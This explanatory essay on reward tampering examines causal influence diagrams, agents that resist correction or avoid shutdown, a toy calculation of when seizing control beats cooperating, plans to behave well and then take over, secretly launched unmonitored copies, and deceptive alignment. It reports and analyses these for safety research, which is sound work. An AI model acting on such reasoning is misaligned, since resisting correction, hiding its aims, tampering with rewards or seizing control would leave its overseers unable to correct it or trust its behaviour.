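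At step 1 in the gridworld, the current reward function gives +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent predicts where the objects would be under each policy and scores those predictions with these values. The honest policy gets 99. The tampering policy gets 99 − 94 = 5, because the rock still counts as −1 whatever the switch's later position. The repaired agent therefore prefers honesty by 94 points, the same margin by which the standard agent preferred tampering.

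In the diagram, the repair removes the direct path from the agent's actions through later reward functions to its objective. The agent would score higher if the current function gave higher rewards, but that function is already fixed when the agent chooses an action, so no action can change it.

The agent needs a way to find out how the reward function would score an imagined state. That is easy in the gridworld, where designers can tell the agent what the switches mean. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the method as easiest to implement when the agent knows the function's parameters. For the office assistant, the reward function is a person's judgment, whose parameters nobody knows. Developers would have to train a model of the overseer from feedback, and the assistant might then have a reason to influence that feedback.

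Whether the repair works also depends on what the current function scores. If it scores contract summaries, a future in which the assistant has edited the terminal gets no extra credit. But if it scores how high the stored number is, it will rate that future highly, and the repair achieves nothing. Everitt and colleagues include a related condition in their proofs, which is that the score for a future step must depend on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function is then in force.

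### Resisting correction

An agent that always uses its current reward function may pursue different goals at different times. It could push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, start clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and consider two ways an agent might handle it when planning.

A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. Suppose the designers of the eight-cell room set both switches wrongly, so that rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. A person will reset the switches after step 10. The agent goes right and up, and by step 2 the rock is in the goal area, where it will score on the remaining 98 steps.

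If the person resets the switches, the agent will pursue diamonds from step 11. It will need three moves to push the diamond into the goal area, where the diamond will stay for the last 87 steps. The function the agent has at the start values that future at 98 − 87 = 11, and a future with no correction at 98. The agent would benefit from keeping the person away from the switches, as long as it lost fewer than 87 points by doing so.

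Everitt and colleagues describe the same behavior in a larger room, where the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks and visiting the user would correct it. A TI-considering agent doesn't touch the switches, but it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The repair removes the agent's reason to change the reward function, but the agent still has a reason to protect it, including from the people who wrote it.

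A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions using its current reward function. In the eight-cell room, it expects 98 points whether or not someone is about to reset the switches, so it has no reason to prevent the correction. Once the switches change, it plans with the new function and goes for the diamond. In the larger room, it gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or tampering with the switches.

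The agent is also indifferent to accidental changes to its reward function. In the original eight-cell problem, it finishes its useful work on step 1 and then has 99 idle steps in a room where two of the eight cells are switches. Its plan gives it no reason to avoid the rock switch. If it wanders onto that switch, its reward function will start to reward rocks, and it will push the rock in. A TI-considering agent would stay off the switch for the same reason it would resist a correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

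*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* also allows for an agent that uses its initial reward function throughout. Accidental changes to the switches would not affect such an agent, and it would have no reason to stop anyone from changing them, but only because it would ignore the change.

Both kinds of planning depend on the reward function being private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that could show its reward function to others might want to change it to convince them it will cooperate. The result for TI-considering agents also requires that the function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise such an agent might alter its function to learn from the user's reaction.

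A TI-ignoring agent doesn't plan for corrections at all, so it may cause side effects that it will later regret. Everitt and colleagues discuss two designs that let an agent anticipate corrections without trying to control them:

- **Direct learning.** The agent aims at a fixed intended reward function that it can't observe or change, and treats what the user provides as evidence about it. In the larger room it goes to the user as soon as possible. By the diagram's rule about information, it can only want this evidence to be more informative, though it might still get information in bad ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user. Designers also have to specify in advance how the evidence relates to the intended function. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.
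- **Counterfactual reward.** The agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then optimizes that function. It may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

They also suggest an agent that learns in one of these ways but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, users could then replace that process, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

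### Corrupted inputs

Using the current reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. Ring and Orseau noted in 2011 that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting design would not keep an agent out of the delusion box. If the current function counts diamonds in a camera image, it gives a high score to any future in which the image shows many diamonds, whether or not they exist.

Everitt and colleagues show this in a variant of the gridworld. The agent sees only four cells, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special cell, as if taping a small picture to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four visible cells with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

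One possible solution is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The function could then withhold reward if the agent had visited the special cell. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, since it can be defined to reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the variant gridworld, it would reward an agent that goes up, goes right and then stops. But Everitt and colleagues concede that designers who know the right policy could simply program it.

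Another solution, from Bill Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its camera input. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens still needs to know where the real diamonds are to predict what it would see if it removed the picture. If the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, the picture does not increase the reward.

This requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's model switched formats, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behavior. The agent may therefore have a reason to preserve its predictive model, and designers again have to choose between TI-considering and TI-ignoring planning.

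The agent's beliefs must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement but notes that an agent with an inaccurate model has more basic problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### The repair in trained agents

Everitt and colleagues mostly reason about agents that plan perfectly with a known objective. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the idea to agents that learn with neural networks. (Language models have since played games from the same collection too, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).)

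The method treats every new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. The agent first learns from data that contain no tampering to estimate how much reward different behavior brings. Later, when it receives a reward that differs from this estimate, it makes two temporary copies of itself. One copy trains with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps. The agent then uses its current estimate to score how both copies would behave, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

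In a version of the rocks and diamonds gridworld, flipping a switch raised the reward for rocks from −1 to +10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch. The agent with the filter never saw the true reward, but it performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on that reward. Results were similar in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

The researchers also examined a common alternative, which penalizes an agent for straying from a policy known to be safe. In each of ten runs of rocks and diamonds, they found no penalty strength that ranked the intended policy above both the safe starting policy and the tampering policy. A penalty strong enough to discourage tampering also discouraged the agent from learning to do the job better.

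The filter needed to look far ahead. It did not reliably prevent hacking when the researchers compared the agent just before and after a single learning update, because by the time the agent's behavior changed, its estimate of what was valuable had also changed, and it approved of the new behavior. An agent that uses its current values as a check has to do so before an experience alters them.

If the estimate of true return is never wrong by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would reduce true return by more than 2ε, since the errors in the two scores can add up to at most 2ε. But ε isn't guaranteed to be small. In one gridworld, an agent with no initial training on clean data did no better than the ordinary learner. Opryshko and colleagues also point to a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts over and over instead of following the track. If the agent's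 estimate already values boosts, the filter will let that behavior through.

Corrupted inputs also caused problems in a gridworld about watering tomatoes, where stepping into a bucket made every cell look like a watered tomato. The filter worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

### What the repaired agent maximizes

In the eight-cell room, the repaired agent takes 99 points of reward when 193 are available. It could predict the other 94, but they would come from a reward function it doesn't have yet, so its objective gives them no weight. Opryshko and colleagues' agent goes further and discards experiences with unusually high reward.

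The repair therefore doesn't make it safe to maximize the reward signal. It produces an agent that pursues whatever its current reward function describes, such as diamonds in the goal area, even when that means receiving less reward. A training process that selected between the two policies in the room by the reward they actually received would pick the tampering policy, which receives 193 compared with 99 for the other.

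The new goal is only as good as the function that defines it. An agent whose current function rewards rocks will gather rocks. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good function. They also say their work is solely about outer alignment, in Hubinger and colleagues' terms. They choose an objective and work out what an agent that maximizes it would have reason to do. A network trained on that objective might learn a different one, in which case their results would not apply to it.

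The diagrams also don't show whether the repaired agent is inner-aligned, because that depends on how the base objective is defined. The agent matches the base objective if it is defined as the score today's reward function would give, but not if it is defined as the reward the agent will actually receive.

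## Why would this lead to taking power instead of harmless self-reward?

An agent whose goal is a high stored number can achieve it easily. The office assistant could edit the terminal's memory to store a 1 after every task. It would then be useless for summarizing contracts, but it would have no obvious reason to bother anyone. If so, a capable reward maximizer would fail harmlessly, by setting its own reward to the maximum and then doing nothing else.

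This objection is sometimes called the Lebowski theorem, after the slacker hero of *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post, traces it to a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a longer version. Suppose a system's reward depends on how many smiles its cameras detect. It could turn the solar system into microscopic smiley faces, but feeding the cameras fake pictures or raising the counter directly would be faster and less risky. For any catastrophic way of getting reward, there seems to be an easier way that harms nobody.

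The office assistant wants the number itself, so a faked number would satisfy it. The usual rebuttal, that a sophisticated agent would know a faked count isn't what its goal is about, may hold for an agent that wants real smiles but not for the office assistant, so we need a different answer to the objection.

### The risk of being switched off

In the Hear This Idea interview, a host objected that changing a line of code is surely easier than taking over the world, so an agent should do that first. Cohen replied that the edit alone isn't good enough. An agent that sets its memory cell to the maximum would still expect people to shut it down the next day, which would end its reward from then on. Its best plan is to make the edit and also stop anyone from reversing it or turning off the computer.

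A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* similarly argues that an agent that directly hacks its reward will lose power within a few days, but one that first builds a second AI to protect its reward can keep that reward at the maximum until the sun burns out. The agent could then be as inert as the objection predicts while the second AI takes power on its behalf.

In the delusion box model, the reward maximizer's behavior depends heavily on the threat of shutdown. Ring and Orseau point out that the agents in the first version of their model are immortal, so they have nothing to lose by using the box. The reward maximizer starts to act like an agent trying to survive only in the second version, where the world can overwrite its code.

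An agent could survive without taking power, though. Ring and Orseau suggest that a similar agent, which pursues a fixed goal, might reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. To conclude that a reward-seeking agent would take power, we also have to assume that removing other people's ability to interfere is more reliable than the alternatives.

Cohen expects this because a maximizer always has reason to make its reward more secure. When a host suggested that an agent might seal itself in and keep showing its camera pieces of paper, he asked what would happen if a comet came. If further effort would raise an agent's chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10^−6 to 1 − 10^−7, Cohen says the agent will make that effort. At one reward per second, a million years contains about 3.2 × 10^13 rewards, so the improvement is worth about 28 million units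 of expected reward.

The effort required for such a gain wouldn't deter the agent unless its objective penalized effort. Cohen says it is unclear how to build in the intuition that spending energy is bad. Designers could reduce the reward when the agent uses energy, but an agent that controlled the reward signal could undo the reduction. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that more energy can always reduce the risk of damage to the camera, whether from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". They conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

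Cohen recognizes one limit. An agent that is already almost certain of maximal reward forever would become wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. It would also be wary of a huge construction project if the project created more risk than it removed. The agent would use any amount of resources on security, but only in ways that made its reward safer.

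### When seizure pays better than cooperation

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows when an agent would get more reward by seizing control than by cooperating. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 per step if it cooperates, but after each step there is a 0.001 chance that people shut it down, after which it gets nothing. It can instead try to seize control at the start. It then gets 1 at every step if it succeeds and 0 at every step if it fails.

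Over H steps, the expected total from cooperation is

0.9 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^(H−1)) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.999^H) / 0.001

An attempt at seizure that succeeds with probability p is worth pH. Seizure is therefore better when

p > 0.9 × (1 − 0.999^H) / (0.001 × H)

| Steps the agent cares about (H) | Expected total from cooperation | Chance of success above which seizure is better |
|---|---|---|
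| 10 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 86 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 569 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 0.09 |

An agent that cares about ten steps would need a 90% chance of success before trying to seize power, but one that cares about 10,000 steps would try with a 10% chance. Cooperation can never bring more than 900 in total reward, because people shut the agent down after about 1,000 steps on average, while the reward from a successful seizure keeps growing with the number of steps the agent cares about.

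A long horizon has this effect only if the agent doubts that its reward will continue. With no risk of shutdown, the threshold is 0.9 at every horizon. With a risk of one in a million per step, it is still about 0.90 at 10,000 steps. The effect depends roughly on the horizon multiplied by the risk per step, which is the expected number of shutdowns over the period the agent cares about. The agent also needs a real chance of success. If p is zero, as the designers of the sealed room intended, the agent won't try to seize control at any horizon.

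Using the same numbers, suppose the agent gives itself a reward of 1 per step and does nothing to protect itself, which raises the chance of shutdown to q per step. Over a very long horizon, its expected total reward is 1/q, compared with 900 for cooperation, so self-reward is better only if q is below about 0.0011. For that to hold, people would have to be barely more likely to switch off an assistant that had stopped working than one that hadn't. A far-sighted agent would therefore reject harmless self-reward and either keep working or seize control.

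Over ten steps, however, self-reward beats cooperation as long as the risk is below about 2.5% per step. An agent that cared only about the current step would reward itself even if it were certain that people would switch it off afterwards, so the Lebowski theorem describes short-sighted agents reasonably well.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats seizing power as instant, but ten steps may be too few for any plan to gain lasting control. It also assumes that success is permanent and that the agent loses everything if it fails, although people might only retrain an agent they caught. Finally, p is the agent's own estimate of its chances, so an overconfident agent might try too early and fail.

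In the model, every step after shutdown also counts as zero reward. An agent that averaged its reward over only the steps when it was running would lose nothing by being switched off, so harmless self-reward would work well for it. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, every step after shutdown would count as the maximum reward.

### Waiting for a plan that works

Perhaps the most important omission is that a real agent could cooperate now and seize control later. Suppose an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps has a 20% chance of seizing control today, but could raise it to 40% by spending 100 steps gaining skills and access. Trying now has an expected reward of 2,000, compared with 900 for cooperating throughout. Waiting raises the expected reward to about 3,670, even with a 10% chance that people shut the agent down in the meantime. So its best plan is to behave well for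 100 steps and then try to seize control.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument without numbers. If people discovered the agent's tampering, they would switch it off, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Until then it would hide its aim and gather power. It might pursue ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion, since they would be trivial compared with what it could get later. The mere possibility of future tampering would give it a reason to deceive people and protect itself now.

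Bengio and colleagues compare training an AI with rewards to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks to get fed, but once it has grown into a grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. The cub's good behavior is poor evidence of what the adult will do. The researchers add that an AI would need electricity and spare parts to keep its computer running, so securing its reward might mean controlling much of the economy.

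An AI may never get a chance to tamper during training, because people are watching. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that understood computers and reinforcement learning well enough could still settle on a proximal model by reasoning alone, without anything like the sheet-of-paper test. It would also see that controlling the signal would bring maximal reward at every step, even when it had no request to fulfill. They describe this as a kind of goal misgeneralization, learning a goal that fits the training data but leads to unwanted behavior later, though they also call it the correct way for such an AI to generalize.

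If this is right, good behavior in tests proves little about a capable, far-sighted agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, so developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term. They applied the argument to long-term planners in general, including those that don't learn from reward.

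One of Cohen's interviewers asked whether a moderately advanced agent might cause a moderate disaster. Cohen doubted it, because the threat of being switched off makes anything short of a complete takeover a poor way to get long-run reward. But an agent that cares only about the near future has no reason to wait, so it may tamper with its reward at the first opportunity, even if people are sure to notice.

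### How long is an episode?

The office assistant handles one contract per episode and gets a separate score for each. If it wants only the score for the current contract, what happens the next day doesn't matter to it. It might edit the terminal if it could do so before the learning algorithm read the score, but it would have no use for lasting control unless it also cared about later scores.

In *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research asks how long an AI will think its episode is once it has the means to do damage. An AI that gets a reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity before then. If an AI instead treats its whole deployment as one long episode, takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward.

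An episode doesn't have to match a single conversation. If the work from many transcripts contributes to one shared reward, those transcripts all belong to the same episode. An AI that gets a separate score for checking its own work is in a different episode when it does the checking.

Developers have some control over this through the tasks they assign. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, May 2026) contrasts an AI told to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with several AIs that each have a small research task and a small budget. A takeover is harder to justify as a way of finishing a small task. But the separate AIs would coordinate less well, much as bureaucracy slows down a large organization.

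Other choices could accidentally lengthen the episode. Companies may want to keep training their AIs on the work they do in deployment, because that would help correct sloppy work. Mallen warns that if this training scored each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, an AI might come to think of the entire deployment as its current episode. It would then have a reason to coordinate all its actions, including subversive ones.

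A time limit is also only as secure as the mechanism that enforces it. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to increase its reward over the next hour. But if a clock ends the hour, the agent might gain by breaking the clock. Designers would then have to consider how long that takes, which may be much less time than taking over the world.

Outsiders could also sway an agent with short episodes by promising it reward later. A hostile government, or an AI that had already taken over, might offer to retroactively reward actions that had helped it. In another essay, Redwood Research judges it worryingly likely that reward-seekers would respond to such distant incentives, and considers the available countermeasures somewhat unreliable.

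### Training for one step at a time

Developers could try to make the horizon as short as possible by training an agent to care about only one step. But useful work often takes many steps, and the early ones may bring no reward themselves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which the agent looks only one step ahead and an overseer does the long-range thinking.

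In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action at step i that leads to the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It must not depend on how the action turned out, because then an action that set up a later trick would earn credit when the trick worked. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that multi-step hacking can return if approval depends on outcomes.

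The MONA paper uses a causal influence diagram to show why the method should work. In the diagram, an ordinary agent's action has paths to every later state and reward, and the agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, so it gains nothing at this step from making a later reward easier to fake.

In one test, an agent scored by moving blocks in a gridworld, and it could obstruct a camera that the reward function depended on. The designers wanted it to score with only one block. Ordinary training taught it to obstruct the camera first and then score twice, but training with MONA did not. This is a small version of seizing the reward channel, since obstructing the camera was useful only for the extra reward it made possible later.

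In another test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

MONA could make an agent less capable, because the agent can learn only those long-term strategies that its overseer recognizes as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who relied on those players' judgment would not have approved it. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems. They did not recommend using it on the systems of the time, because they thought those could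 still do only limited harm.

MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to manipulate the overseer into approving its current action. It can't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user. It removes the incentive for longer schemes, but the agent may still attempt them if it picked up other motives elsewhere in its training.

If it works, it may produce an agent that, at each action, cares only about that action's return. Redwood Research points out in *Fitness-Seekers* that taking over the world with a single action would be nearly impossible. Developers could recover some of the lost performance by setting the approval to zero after training. Every action would then share the same final reward, and the agent would have as much reason as an ordinary reward-seeker to do the whole task well.

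But several actions might still add up to a takeover. Once the agent took the final action and gained control of the reward system, it would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that made this possible. If it could foresee this, it would have no reason to take those earlier actions. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because the agent would give up almost nothing by rewarding them. Even a slight tendency to reciprocate would be enough to make the takeover work.

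### When a modest goal is enough

In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that an agent with short episodes might eventually take over, even though people can easily satisfy its goal by giving it a high score for one task. Mallen calls this "outcome enforcement". The argument applies to reward-seekers and to other AIs that want something close to reward, such as being deployed.

Mallen argues that how reliably an agent can get what it wants matters, as well as how much it wants. People are unpredictable, perhaps especially while AI is upsetting the balance of power. Once an AI is confident enough that it can overpower people, taking a high score by force may be safer than waiting for them to award it. By then it may not need to fight. If earlier AIs have produced work that only looks good, the developers may have little idea what is happening in their own project, and an AI could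 steer it without their noticing.

The toy model shows why rewarding cooperation more generously might not prevent this. Suppose people raise the reward for cooperation from 0.9 to 1, so that the agent has nothing to gain per step by seizing control. Over 10,000 steps, the threshold probability of success only rises from 0.09 to 0.10, because nearly all of the agent's expected loss comes from the risk of shutdown. Over ten steps, it rises from 0.90 to more than 0.99. An agent with a short horizon would then need to be almost certain of success, but the AIs Mallen describes might be capable enough to have that certainty.

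Reward on a single episode is an unambitious goal, and Mallen is not sure that it would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. Each copy of the AI would also want only its own reward, so the copies would have to find a way to work together. Mallen expects sufficiently capable AIs to find one.

Mallen also describes a less direct route, in which a weaker AI might secretly start copies of itself on the company's computers to look around without being monitored. Such a copy would already have broken the rules, so it would have a reason to keep hiding what it did, and a long period of unsupervised thinking might lead it to more ambitious goals. Mallen concedes that it's unclear why the copy would help the AI that started it, since an unmonitored copy would probably expect no training and therefore no reward.

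Finally, Mallen is not sure whether an AI capable of taking over would still be a reward-seeker. Competition between goals, or the AI's own reflection on what it wants, might favor more ambitious goals. Developers with abundant AI labor might also shape the goals of new systems directly, relying less on rewards. This could make the systems safer, but an AI that no longer sought reward would not necessarily be less inclined to take power.

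## Does an agent that seizes its reward count as inner-aligned?

Suppose the office assistant has locked the overseer out of the terminal and types a 1 after every task, whether or not there is a summary. This is clearly bad, but whether it is a failure of inner alignment depends on what "base objective" means, and Hubinger and colleagues use the term in ways that support more than one answer.

Their definition, the criterion by which training selects among models, seems to refer to the stored number, because the learning algorithm reads nothing else. But they also describe inner misalignment as optimizing for something other than the "specified reward function", which sounds like a written rule. And in their maze example, the objective depends on whether the agent reaches a door, which is a fact about the maze, not about a computer's memory. These differences don't matter in a maze, because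 the agent can't access the computer that records the reward.

### Three candidates for the base objective

The base objective could be the honest score, meaning the reward function as applied to the situations the designers had in mind, in which the overseer reads the summary and types an honest opinion. The assistant earned high honest scores in training, but now it collects 1s that no undisturbed overseer would give. Its goal matched the base objective in training but no longer does, so on this reading the assistant is not inner-aligned. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned. Their example is an agent that heads for red objects instead of doors.

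The usual fix for pseudo-alignment works badly here, though. Developers can correct the red-door agent by adding mazes with blue doors, where going to red objects earns nothing. Suppose they add training episodes in which the assistant can reach the keyboard. If it types a 1, the learning algorithm reads a 1, and the update makes seizing the keyboard more likely. If somebody changes the number to 0 before the algorithm reads it, the stored number is also 0, so the episode still doesn't separate the two goals. More training on the same signal can therefore make this kind of inner misalignment worse.

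The base objective could also be the output of the reward function as a program, wherever it runs and whatever input it receives. For example, an automatic grader might replace the overseer. If the assistant gives the grader a file that causes it to wrongly output a 1, the program has still output a 1. Editing the terminal's memory, however, would not change the program's output.

An assistant whose goal was a high output from the program would be inner-aligned in this sense. It would have a reason to take control of everything the grader sees, but no reason to edit the terminal's memory. The assistant in the example has the goal of a high stored number and would use either method, so its goal doesn't match the program's output.

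The phrase "wherever it runs" also leaves two questions open. One is whether the grader is still the same program if the assistant rewrites it to output 1 for everything. The other is whether the scores count if the assistant copies the grader to another computer and runs it on one perfect summary a million times.

If the base objective is the number that enters the training update, the assistant's objective matches it exactly. The assistant is then inner-aligned, and seizing the keyboard is a competent way to pursue the base objective. The failure is in outer alignment, because the designers wanted good summaries, not a high number in memory.

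Even this definition fails in some cases. In a discussion on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher's page for brief thoughts, Alex Turner imagined an AI that copies itself to another server before the original lab blows up. The memory that held its reward no longer exists and no algorithm is training it, so Turner asked what "reward" would mean for it. Paul Christiano agreed that the term becomes ambiguous in such cases, but thought that for an ordinary episode of deployment it clearly means the reward the episode would have received if the developers had selected it for training. Turner accepted this for cases such as a language model that assists with research. By Christiano's test, an assistant that controls the terminal during ordinary deployment still gets its reward of 1, even if nobody is training it that day.

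| Base objective | Does the assistant's goal match it? | Does it match what the designers want? |
|---|---|---|
| The honest score | No | Yes, if the overseer judges well |
| The program's output | No | Only while the program's inputs are accurate |
| The stored number | Yes | No |

### What the verdict changes

The overseer is locked out of the office in every row of the table, but the choice of base objective changes where a developer would look for the fault. If the base objective is the honest score, the developer should look for ways to make the assistant's goal carry over to new situations. If it is the stored number, more work on inner alignment is pointless, because the assistant is already fully inner-aligned.

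No row of the table has a yes in both columns for this assistant. The puzzle arises because people combine a yes from the bottom row with a yes from the top. The assistant is inner-aligned if the base objective is the stored number, because that is what it wants. The setup is outer-aligned if the base objective is the honest score, because the overseer judges fairly. Let G be the assistant's goal, B the base objective and D what the designers want. If G = B and B = D, then G = D. But if B₁ is the stored number and B₂ is the honest score, then G = B₁ and B₂ = D do not determine whether G = D. People easily confuse the two objectives because they are almost always equal during training.

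So the two-part scheme is logically valid, as long as "base objective" means the same thing in both parts. Giving an agent credit for satisfying only one part is riskier. A second assistant could have the same training record as the first but care about good summaries for their own sake. If the base objective is the stored number, the second assistant is inner-misaligned, yet any sensible designer would prefer it.

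### The Catch-22

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn somewhat like the human brain, found the same difficulty by thinking about how such a system would learn. In his model, one part of the AI generates plans and a learned "value function" estimates how good each plan is. A separate part computes the actual reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the value function when its estimates are wrong.

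For Byrnes, inner alignment means the value function agrees with the reward. This differs somewhat from the 2019 usage, which was about a search process that produces a whole planning agent from scratch, as evolution produced humans. Byrnes reused the terms because he thinks the two cases have a lot in common, but he warns readers not to confuse them.

He calls the dilemma a Catch-22. If the value function becomes perfectly accurate at predicting how much reward each plan will bring, then a plan to hack into the part that computes reward and set the reward to infinity will look extremely attractive, and the agent will carry it out. If the value function does not become perfectly accurate, it disagrees with the reward, which is inner misalignment by definition.

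Suppose the office assistant's value function assigns 0.7 to honest work, which is correct, and 0.05 to seizing the keyboard, which would actually store a reward of 1. The second estimate is too low by 0.95. An update that corrects it makes the assistant a perfect predictor of its reward, but also makes seizing the keyboard the highest-valued plan available.

Both halves of the dilemma need qualification. An agent that predicts its reward perfectly will tamper only if tampering increases its expected reward, and the risk of being switched off may mean that it doesn't. The other half, that an agent which mispredicts its reward is inner-misaligned, is true by definition, but the definition covers very different errors. It applies both to an assistant that underestimates the reward for seizing the keyboard and to one that wrongly expects a reward of 0.9 for shredding the contract, though only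 the second error is worrying.

Byrnes calls an update good if it brings the value function's current estimate of which plans are good closer to what the designers intended, and bad if it moves that estimate further away. He uses this test instead of asking whether the update improves inner or outer alignment. The designers would rate seizing the keyboard at 0. If an update raises the assistant's estimate from 0.05 to 1, the estimate's error in predicting reward falls from 0.95 to 0, but its distance from the designers' rating grows from 0.05 to 1. Byrnes concedes that this update increases inner alignment, but he still doesn't want it and sees the task as preventing it.

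This is a standard for judging updates, and Byrnes doesn't claim it is a method for producing good ones. The learning algorithm receives the rewards but not the designers' intentions. As with Cohen's proximal model, no history of rewards can be evidence against a value function that assigns high value to reward signals themselves. When the agent first thinks of hacking its own reward, the value function has to evaluate a thought unlike any it has data on. It does this by comparing parts of the new thought with parts of earlier ones, and Byrnes expects errors to be most likely in such cases.

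Byrnes puts some hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, because it could connect the designers' intentions to the agent's goals without relying on rewards for behavior. A system that read the agent's plans could lower the reward whenever the agent thought about seizing the keyboard, before it acted. Byrnes expects many such schemes to fail. He also notes that sorting problems into inner and outer sometimes breaks down once the reward depends on the agent's thoughts. This seems to favor his standard, because we can still ask whether an update brought the agent closer to what we wanted. Turner goes further and rejects the split between inner and outer alignment altogether.

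Opryshko and colleagues tested a filter similar to the one Byrnes proposed, but theirs evaluates each update against the agent's current values rather than the designers' intentions.

### Does a high training score settle it?

If inner alignment means agreement with the reward, one might hope to measure it by the reward an agent earns. Cohen and Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term with other researchers, argued about whether this works in the comments on Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The post presented a pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure. Cohen and his colleagues proposed an imitator of this kind again in 2024.

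Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, had suggested training a neural network to do something similar, with this reward for each prediction:

1 − (1 − δ) × max over outcomes i of [ (pᵢ + ε) / (qᵢ + ε) ]

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives to outcome i, qᵢ is the true probability, and δ and ε are settings between 0 and 1. A perfect prediction earns δ. A prediction that gives some outcome far too much probability earns a negative reward, and asking the user earns 0, so a network that isn't sure does best to ask. Kosoy thought the exact formula was probably not quite right.

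Hubinger replied that nothing guarantees the trained network would be optimizing anything like this reward. Cohen answered that a lack of guarantees is a problem with deep learning in general. He argued that a network that wasn't optimizing the reward would score below the best possible in training, so to the extent that training approached the best possible score, the network would behave safely in deployment.

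Hubinger said Cohen was using "inner alignment" very differently from the 2019 paper, and that the claim is false for deceptively aligned models. Such a model has some other goal but performs well in training because doing so serves that goal. Training might also produce a model with a simpler goal that is easier to find, even if it earns somewhat less reward. Cohen then agreed that training with this reward could produce a deceptive model that makes one well-timed error.

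Kosoy pursued a related defense, in which developers run the network in n synthetic environments, each for as long as they plan to deploy it. The chance of a failure in deployment should then fall roughly in proportion to 1/n. Hubinger accepted that this might work against random errors, but not against a model that waits for a sign that training is over. One such sign would be the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number published as a factoring challenge, which trainers can't show the model unless they know them.

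Kosoy answered that a network trained only on synthetic worlds, and deployed in a world drawn from the same distribution, would have no such sign to wait for. Hubinger doubted that any competitive system could remain that ignorant, since it could learn what year it is from internet text alone.

Hubinger also gave a toy model of why deception might win. Take an aligned agent and a deceptive one that plan in the same way and differ only in their goals, U. Writing K for the length of the shortest program that describes something,

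K(aligned agent) − K(deceptive agent) ≈ K(U aligned) − K(U deceptive)

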